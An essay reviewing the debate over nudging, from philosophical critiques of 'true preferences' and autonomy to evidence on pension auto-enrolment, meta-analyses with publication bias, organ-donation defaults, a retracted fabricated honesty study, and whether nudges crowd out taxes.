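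Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that the case for nudging assumes a perfectly rational person inside each of us, trapped in a faulty psychological shell. They find no basis in psychology for believing in such a person.

"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes a man called Joe, who takes whichever of fruit and cake is at the front of the counter. It compares him with SuperReasoner, who shares Joe's feelings but has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this doesn't tell him how to weigh health against pleasure, and there may be no correct answer. If there isn't, he can take the one at the front, as Joe does, without making an error of reasoning. Correcting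 all of Joe's mistakes would then reveal no hidden preference for a planner to satisfy.

This is convincing about fruit and cake, but it doesn't apply everywhere, as Infante and colleagues acknowledge. Some households buy electricity from a supplier that charges more than its rivals for exactly the same product, and we can call that a mistake without a theory of the inner self.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to judge what is better for a person without relying on hidden preferences. According to Infante and colleagues, Bernheim and Rangel's method separates the options from the conditions of the choice, such as the position of the food. One option counts as better for a person only if changing the conditions never reverses the choice.

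The Cornell mug experiment illustrates what this method can and can't settle. Suppose a student would choose $4 over a mug but, if she owned the mug, would refuse to sell it for less than $7. By this method, the mug is worth more than $3 and less than $8 to her. A policy that gave her a mug and charged her $2 would make her better off, and one that charged her $10 would make her worse off, but the method doesn't determine whether she would gain or lose at $5.

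It therefore gives no answer wherever a nudge could change the choice, since a nudge works by changing the conditions. Bernheim and Rangel suggest throwing out choices that people made when they could not attend properly, process the information or carry out their intentions. The result then depends on which choices are thrown out. In a 1998 experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers picked a free snack to be delivered a week later, and more of them picked unhealthy snacks when choosing in the late afternoon, when they were hungry, than after lunch. A planner could discard the afternoon choices because hunger distorts judgment, or the after-lunch choices because people with full stomachs forget what hunger is like.

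Sunstein accepts that the "as judged by themselves" criterion sometimes doesn't settle which option is better, and he sorts nudges by how well it works. It works for a forgetful heart patient who welcomes text reminders to take his pills, and for a smoker who wants to quit and is grateful for a warning that helps. It doesn't work for Mary, whose employer enrols her in a health insurance plan, because she would be equally content with the cheap plan or the expensive one, whichever was the default. For cases like hers, Sunstein writes, "there is no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", meaning a direct inquiry into which plan would be better for her. He adds that people's judgments still rule out some nudges, such as one that leaves diners with salads they dislike.

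Sugden doubts that even people like Mary stay content. A patient may agree to an operation after his doctor stresses its benefits, then read a website that stresses its dangers and wish he had refused. Because his judgment varies with the context, the doctor can't use it to decide which context to put him in.

Hausman, a philosopher who had earlier defended working out people's true preferences, now thinks that nudgers should stop trying. He would have them rely on rules of thumb: fruit is healthier than chocolate mousse, health is good for people, and mousse has no other benefit of general importance. These rules aren't certain enough to justify banning mousse, but they do justify putting the fruit in front, because anyone who wants mousse can still take it. This is the most workable defence of nudging, but it allows officials to act on a view of what is good for people that some of those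 people don't share, which the condition "as judged by themselves" was supposed to prevent.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, still thinks the search for true preferences can be rescued. He distinguishes reasoning well from having coherent attitudes, and argues that a planner needs only the second idea, which doesn't require an inner reasoner. That may remove the strange psychology, but Joe's attitudes could be equally coherent whether he ranked fruit or cake first.

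### What a planner would need to know

Even if people have true preferences, an official may be unable to find them out. Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, compare nudgers to the central planners whom the economist Friedrich Hayek criticised for assuming that they could collect knowledge scattered among millions of people. They list what a planner would have to know:

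- what people truly prefer
- how strong each bias is
- what people already do to control themselves, and how a policy would affect it
- how one bias interacts with another
- whether help would make people lose the habit of self-control
- how much people differ in all of these respects

Interactions between biases can easily spoil a sensible-looking policy. Suppose a dessert will do a man 10 units of harm. He gives future harm only 70 per cent of its weight, but he also overestimates the harm by 40 per cent, so he counts it as 0.7 × 14 = 9.8, and his two errors almost cancel. A planner who had measured only his present bias would add a tax worth 3 units, and the man would then give up desserts that he was right to eat. Rizzo and Whitman also complain that nudgers worry about people who neglect the future and overlook those who are so careful that they later regret enjoying too little.

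Rizzo and Whitman sometimes demand more knowledge than a planner needs. An employer has to choose a default for the pension plan anyway, and needs to know only which of two defaults is likely to be better. Justifying "not enrolled" takes just as much knowledge as justifying "enrolled." Their objection is much stronger against a tax, because the planner has to set the right rate and could instead leave people alone.

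When direct evidence about welfare is missing, Thaler and Sunstein suggest that the planner adopt the option most people pick when they must choose, require everyone to choose, or set the default that fewest people reject. They admit that the majority's choice may itself depend on the starting point. Counting rejections has the same weakness. Most drivers in Pennsylvania and New Jersey kept their state's default on the right to sue, although the two defaults were opposite, so a default that few people reject may still not suit them.

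### People who differ

Any single default will be wrong for someone. Suppose a firm enrols 100 new employees in its pension plan by default. For 80 of them, joining is worth $400 a year, because the firm adds to their savings. The other 20 have expensive credit-card debts and would do better to pay those off. If 10 of the 20 opt out and the other 10 never get round to it, losing $300 each, the 80 gain $32,000 in total and the 10 who stay in lose $3,000.

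Thaler and Sunstein acknowledge that enrolment may harm people who are very short of cash, but they expect the gains to exceed the losses, as they do in this example. But the people who lose are both short of money and bad at filling in forms, so they are the people a paternalist hopes to protect. The test that Camerer and colleagues proposed can overlook them, because it considers how much a policy burdens people who don't make mistakes, and those people opt out with almost no trouble.

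### Officials make mistakes too

Officials and voters have the same kinds of minds as everyone else, so Glaeser argues that the evidence on human error should make people trust governments less. A woman choosing a car has good reason to find out which one is best, but an official choosing for her loses nothing if he gets it wrong, and a single vote almost never decides an election. In a 1998 poll, 63 per cent of Americans wrongly thought that the government spent more on foreign aid than on Medicare, its health insurance for the elderly. Glaeser also thinks that lobbyists can mislead a few officials more cheaply than advertisers can mislead millions of shoppers. Ten companies each spent more on advertising in 2004 than all the candidates for Congress and the presidency raised together, although he concedes that total spending doesn't show what it costs to change one mind.

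In a blog post quoted on the Volokh Conspiracy, Sunstein replied that the errors of officials are a strong reason to prefer nudges, because people can ignore a bad nudge but not a bad ban. Glaeser agrees that nudges usually do less damage, but thinks their errors are more likely to go unnoticed. Voters can see the size of a tax, and the people who pay it complain. It is hard to measure whether a public campaign has frightened people too much, and politicians who run one tend to gain support.

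Glaeser also fears that soft measures lead to hard ones. The United States began with a warning about cigarettes in 1964, and heavier taxes and restrictions came as opinion turned against smoking. This sequence fits his argument, but the warnings may not have caused the taxes, since both may have followed from the discovery that smoking kills people. The average American smoked 2,772 cigarettes in 1963 and 1,326 in 2004. Smoking is also a weak example of the danger he describes, because Glaeser himself counts this fall as a success for paternalism.

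### Freedom and control

Nudges leave every option open, yet many people are uneasy when governments use them. *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) argues that a 2010 essay by Hausman and Brynn Welch best explains this unease. The essay distinguishes freedom, which depends on what a person can choose, from autonomy, which is a person's control over their own deliberation. An employer who persuades staff to save by giving them reasons respects both. If he instead sets a default because he knows staff won't get round to changing it, they remain free, but their savings reflect his tactics as well as their own evaluation.

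Hausman and Welch compare a seat belt law with an imaginary programme that flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television screens too briefly for anyone to notice. The driver who buckles up to avoid a fine knows what the state is doing to her and decides to obey, whereas the viewer doesn't know that anyone is influencing him. The subliminal message may therefore threaten liberty more than the fine does, although it punishes nobody. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Gingerich (2015) quotes, also sees "an element of insult" in nudging.

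Critics of nudging concede several points. If some influence is unavoidable, as in the cafeteria, the director may choose which. Cooling-off periods and rules that make people answer yes or no don't push people in a particular direction and may help them think. A nudge may also distort a person's reasoning no more than the arrangement it replaced. But the critics still see a difference between a choice that happens to depend on where the cake is and one where somebody put the cake there to influence it.

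Sunstein answers in *Misconceptions about nudges* that calorie labels and warnings make people better able to choose for themselves. In *The Ethics of Nudging*, he adds that a good default can free people to spend their limited time and attention on what matters most to them. Both points are fair, but only the first defends nudges as a help in making decisions, since a default works by sparing people the decision.

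The harder problem is that defaults work through inertia, so staying in one doesn't show approval. A woman who stays in a pension plan may approve of it or may never have opened the letter. Her employer can't treat her silence as consent, and the freedom to opt out is of little use to her if she doesn't know she has it. This is a reason to make opting out simple and to remind people that they can, even if fewer of them then stay. Going back to a default of no pension would hardly solve the problem, since the same inertia would keep other people out.

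### How governments took it up

Nudging attracted politicians on both the left and the right. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, noted that Thaler and Sunstein had advised Barack Obama and that David Cameron's Conservatives had welcomed them in Britain. Sunstein went on to run the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In 2010 Cameron's government set up the Behavioural Insights Team in the Cabinet Office to apply behavioural research to policy. The government turned the team into a partly independent company in 2014, and the charity Nesta took full ownership in 2021.

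One of the team's early projects rewrote reminders to people who were late paying their tax. According to *Exploring the behavioural political economy of nudging*, the new letters compared them with other taxpayers. Infante and colleagues point out that such letters are not paternalistic, because they help the public finances rather than the recipient. Much of what governments call nudging is of this kind, so the argument about people's own good neither supports nor counts against it.

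In September 2015 Obama signed Executive Order 13707, which told federal agencies to look for ways to use behavioural research. It asked them to simplify forms, present information more clearly, and consider how many options to offer, in what order, and with which default. The White House team that helped agencies carry it out stopped work after Obama left office in 2017, though a similar group elsewhere in the government continued.

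Some pension laws now require employers to nudge workers into saving. UK employers began enrolling workers automatically in 2012, under the Pensions Act 2008. The duty covers employees aged between 22 and the state pension age who earn more than £10,000 a year. They can opt out, but the employer has to enrol them again about every three years. In the United States, the SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 requires most new workplace savings plans to enrol staff automatically from 2025, with contributions starting at between 3 and 10 per cent of pay and rising by one percentage point a year to at least 10 per cent. Very small and very new businesses are exempt. A strict libertarian would still object to both laws because they compel employers to enrol workers, and the British law also compels most employers to contribute.

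The same research explains why a tedious form can keep people from something they want. Thaler calls this kind of obstacle "sludge". Since the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, American agencies have had to get approval for their forms and estimate the hours people will spend on them. In 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to also count the effort of finding out about a benefit and the stress of applying for it. Sludge created by businesses has proved harder to remove. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up for one, but an appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025, days before its main requirements were due to take effect.

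## How much nudges change behaviour

Laws that make employers enrol their staff in pension plans draw on evidence that began with a study of one company. In April 1998, a large American health care and insurance firm began enrolling all new employees in its retirement plan unless they refused, saving 3 per cent of their pay in a cautious fund. Before then, new employees had to sign up. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) compared people who joined in the year after the change with people who joined in the year before, when each group had been at the firm for 3 to 15 months. In the earlier group, 37 per cent were in the plan, against 86 per cent in the later one. Participation rose from 22 to 81 per cent among black employees and from 43 to 88 per cent among white employees, which narrowed the gap between them.

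But inertia also kept people at a low rate. In the later group, 76 per cent of savers paid in 3 per cent, a rate that only about one saver in ten had chosen before. The average contribution among savers fell from 7.4 to 4.4 per cent of pay. If non-savers count as zero, average saving rose only from 2.7 per cent of pay (0.37 × 7.4) to 3.8 per cent (0.86 × 4.4), although participation more than doubled. Madrian and Shea estimated that 12 per cent of the new employees were at 3 per cent when they would otherwise have picked another rate, probably a higher one in most cases. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes their warning that automatic enrolment might lower total saving after a few years.

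Thaler and Benartzi designed Save More Tomorrow to get people past the low starting rate. Employees agree now to put part of each future pay rise into their pension. People with present bias find this easier to accept because the sacrifice comes later, and they don't feel a loss because their take-home pay never falls. At the first company to try it, employees who joined raised their saving from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent of their pay in just over three years. But they had chosen to join, so their results are a poor guide to what happens when a firm raises everyone's contributions by default.

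### Where the extra saving goes

Most early studies looked at people who stayed with one employer. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much of the effect remains after people change jobs. At nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, they compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. A projection from employees' first year, using the optimistic assumptions of earlier research, gives an increase in saving of 2.6 per cent of income. Choi and colleagues counted only money that stayed in retirement accounts and estimated an increase of 0.6 per cent.

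For example, suppose an employer has two groups of employees, all earning $40,000, and automatically enrols only one group. The table gives the average annual saving per employee.

| What is counted | Must sign up | Enrolled automatically | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions in the first year | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Contributions over the whole time at the firm | $1,600 | $2,300 | $700 |
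| The same, minus employer money that leavers forfeit | $1,400 | $2,000 | $600 |
| The same, minus what leavers withdraw as cash | $840 | $1,040 | $200 |

The difference narrows in the second row because people who have to sign up gradually do so, and often choose higher rates than the default. It narrows again because many firms take back their own contributions from people who leave within a few years. The last row assumes that leavers withdraw 40 per cent of their savings in the first group and 48 per cent in the second. At the real firms they withdrew 42 per cent on average, and about 9 points more among people under the automatic policies, because more of them had small balances. An employer could close an account holding less than $1,000 and post the employee a cheque, and almost all of that money left the pension system. Together, these adjustments reduce the increase from 2.5 per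 cent of pay to 0.5 per cent.

Automatic yearly increases added even less, about 0.2 per cent of income at firms that already enrolled people automatically. At 21 firms, only 43 per cent of employees took the first increase and 29 per cent the third, although an earlier study had suggested that 85 per cent would accept them. Most of those who accepted would probably have raised their contributions anyway. When Choi and colleagues substituted the higher acceptance rates at plans run by the investment company Vanguard, the effect at the firms with automatic increases rose to about 1 per cent of income.

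Nine firms are a small sample, and 0.6 per cent of income is not trivial. At the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, it was 19 per cent more saving than in the comparison group. The withdrawals are also largely an American problem, since British savers generally can't touch their pensions until their mid-fifties. Opt-outs among British workers did not increase when the minimum contribution rose from 2 to 5 and then 8 per cent of pay, though by then opting out also meant giving up more of the employer's money.

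People may partly offset extra saving by borrowing more. Choi and colleagues cite a larger study in which extra unsecured debt offset about 20 per cent of the pension saving that automatic enrolment created. The same people were less likely to fall into financial distress, so their borrowing doesn't seem to have been ruinous.

### One average for every nudge

Defaults are only one kind of nudge. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 200 studies of many kinds of nudge, from food labels to reminders. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, after a correction to the paper's first version. If an outcome follows a bell curve, about two thirds of nudged people would be above the average for people who were not nudged.

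Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and estimated an average effect of 0.04. The estimate was zero for nudges that provide information and 0.01 for reminders and similar help. For changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, it was 0.12, but the data were inconclusive about whether there was an average effect. Overall, the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one, so the paper's title does not mean that nudges have been shown to do nothing.

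Publication bias can make a tiny effect look large even when no one cheats. Suppose a reminder raises the share of people who renew a licence by 1 percentage point, and hundreds of teams test it in trials so small that chance typically moves the result by 3 points. A result must then reach about 5.9 points to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant increases, they will publish about one trial in twenty, and the average published effect will be about 7 points. If the trials were a hundred times larger, chance would typically move results by only 0.3 points, so journals would publish most of them and the average published effect would be close to 1 point.

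DellaVigna and the public policy researcher Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem by obtaining all 126 trials that two American nudge units had run, published or not, covering 23 million people. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that the units' nudges raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals.

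Choi and colleagues report that publication bias accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of the shrinkage. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in the nudges, since the units mostly sent letters and emails, while academics more often approached people in person. The units' trials also did not test changes of default, so 1.4 points is not a fair estimate of their effect.

An effect of 1.4 percentage points can still be worth having. In the units' trials it was an 8 per cent improvement, so about 17.5 per cent of people would have acted without a nudge. If a tax office sends a million people a letter that works this well, 189,000 will pay instead of 175,000, and 811,000 still won't. At 50 cents a letter, each extra payer costs about $36, or almost nothing if the office was going to write to them anyway and changes only the wording. A trial would need about 12,000 people in each group to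 have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, far more than most academic studies have.

### Does the average mean anything?

The nudges behind these averages had very different effects. Data Colada used the collection to criticise meta-analysis in general, because an average of 447 such different effects doesn't describe any of them. One study in it found that cafeteria customers ate more when staff served bigger portions, with an effect of 3.08 standard deviations. The figure was extremely large because customers who cleared their plates all got the same score, which left little variation to divide by. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8 standard deviations.

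Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the corrected averages near zero depend on statistical models that assume the true effects of nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. Of the published estimates, 91 per cent are positive, and many are just above zero. A bell curve centred there would mean that nearly half of all nudges backfire, so the models imply that researchers found many harmful effects and didn't publish them. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges helped a little and a few helped a lot. Even in the model that Maier and colleagues used, the nudges that work have an average effect of 0.26.

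This is a good argument against concluding that no nudge works. The 0.26 is less useful to an official, who can't choose only the nudges that will succeed. If half of all nudges moved behaviour by 0.26 in the right direction and half by 0.26 in the wrong one, a nudge picked at random would have no effect on average.

Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, conclude that nobody can reliably predict when a nudge will work, so at present officials can't choose one much better than at random. They compare nudging to a sleeping pill that adds 8 minutes of sleep a night on average, but could add 108 minutes or take away 92. Even defaults can fail. In one study, attendance for colonoscopies was 22 per cent lower among people who were sent an appointment by post than among people who had to arrange their own. They also report an average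 effect of 0.23 in preregistered studies, where researchers have less room to search for a favourable result.

More data have not settled how much nudges change behaviour. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average effect was 0.27, or 0.29 after one correction for bias and 0.004 after another. A government considering a nudge would be sensible to run its own large trial first and publish the result either way.

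### Organ donors on paper

The best-known default concerns organ donation. In some countries people have to sign up as donors, and in others the law presumes consent unless they object. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries and found registration rates nearly 60 percentage points higher where the law presumed consent. About 12 per cent of Germans had agreed to donate, while almost every Austrian counted as a donor.

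Presumed consent raises organ donations much less than it raises consent rates, if at all. Only about one person in a hundred dies in circumstances that allow donation, and in most countries doctors still consult the family, who can infer little about what the person wanted from the fact that he never objected. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised donations by about 16 per cent. In 2019, Adam Arshad and colleagues compared 17 countries that presumed consent with 18 that didn't, and found no significant difference in donations from people who had died. Mattea Dallacker and colleagues reported in 2024 that five countries that switched to presumed consent, including Sweden and Chile, saw no increase.

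Such comparisons cover few countries and could miss a modest effect. But Spain, which has one of the highest donation rates in the world, adopted presumed consent in 1979, and its rate rose mainly after 1989, when the country began putting trained transplant coordinators in hospitals. Thaler and Sunstein would rather ask people directly whether they want to donate, for example when they renew a driving licence, than presume consent.

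### A fabricated result about honesty

In 2012, Lisa Shu, Dan Ariely and three colleagues reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration at the top instead of the bottom. Their field evidence came from an American car insurer whose customers stated their mileage. Higher mileage usually raises the premium, so customers have a reason to understate it. Those who signed at the top reported about 10 per cent more miles than those who signed at the bottom.

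Governments liked the idea because moving a signature box to the top of a form is free. The US government's behavioural team tried it on a form for companies that sell to federal agencies, and reported that it brought in an extra $1.59 million in fees in one quarter. But in 2020 the original researchers and two others published six new experiments in which signing at the top made no difference. They also released the insurance data.

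The following year, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson showed on their blog that someone had fabricated those data. Drivers' mileages normally cluster around a typical value, but these were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 miles, with none higher. The journal retracted the article. Ariely, who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied fabricating them, and the insurer said they did not match what it had supplied.

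The six failures would be reason enough to drop the technique even without the fabrication. The retraction doesn't affect the government's trial, which used separate data, but one good quarter is weak evidence. Nor does it affect the research on pension defaults or the nudge units' trials, which use records from other sources. It does give readers less reason to trust a striking published result, because this one took nine years to expose. Corrections for publication bias can't help, since they adjust for missing studies, not invented ones. Szaszi and colleagues know of no estimate of how much fraud has inflated the average effects.

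### Nudges or taxes and rules?

The small effects have led some former supporters to ask whether nudging distracts governments from stronger measures. The psychologist Nick Chater, who had advised Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, and George Loewenstein, who had helped to propose asymmetric paternalism, argued in a paper published online in 2022 that it does. They distinguish the "i-frame", aimed at helping individuals behave better within the existing system, from the "s-frame", aimed at changing the system through taxes, regulation and public provision. In their view, behavioural scientists have focused on the i-frame and unintentionally helped companies that oppose s-frame changes. The oil company BP, for instance, promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint and offered a calculator to measure it, which draws attention to drivers and away from oil producers.

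Pensions are one of their examples. Australia makes employers pay 12 per cent of wages into workers' pensions. A study cited by Choi and colleagues found that people offset about 30 per cent of the increase in compulsory saving by saving less elsewhere or borrowing more. At that rate, a compulsory contribution of 1 per cent of pay would raise saving by 0.7 per cent of pay, slightly more than Choi and colleagues' estimate for the automatic policies. But a compulsory scheme also forces saving on people who would have been right to opt out because they have expensive debts.

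Experiments suggest that nudges can reduce support for other policies. In 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein reported six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Participants were less willing to support a carbon tax when they also had the option of enrolling households in green electricity by default. The researchers thought the default offered false hope of a painless solution. The effect went away when they told participants how little the default would achieve and played down the cost of the tax.

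These experiments show that nudges can weaken support for a tax in a survey, but they don't show that any government dropped a tax because it had a nudge. America's Senate rejected a broad energy tax in 1993, fifteen years before *Nudge* was published. Britain announced a levy on sugary drinks in 2016, six years after it set up its nudge unit. Manufacturers cut the sugar in their drinks to avoid the levy, which helped even shoppers who ignored it. Opposition from voters and industry seems more likely than enthusiasm for nudges to block such taxes.

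Defenders of nudging also reply that nudges and taxes work together. Thaler and Sunstein argued in 2008 for making polluters pay, and they have never presented nudges as a replacement for taxes. A nudge can achieve some of a tax's effect when no legislature will pass the tax. In an American trial with 600,000 households, those that regularly received letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours' cut it by about 2 per cent. Mertens and colleagues report that this equals the effect of a short-term price rise of 11 to 20 per cent. The saving shrinks by 10 to 20 per cent a year once the letters stop, according to Conti and colleagues.

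The distinction is also less clear in practice than in Chater and Loewenstein's argument. A law that makes employers enrol their staff is regulation for the employer and a nudge for the worker. Choi and colleagues suggest combining automatic enrolment with tighter limits on early withdrawals or with some compulsory saving. The limits would reduce how much people withdraw when they change jobs, and compulsory saving would raise contributions directly.
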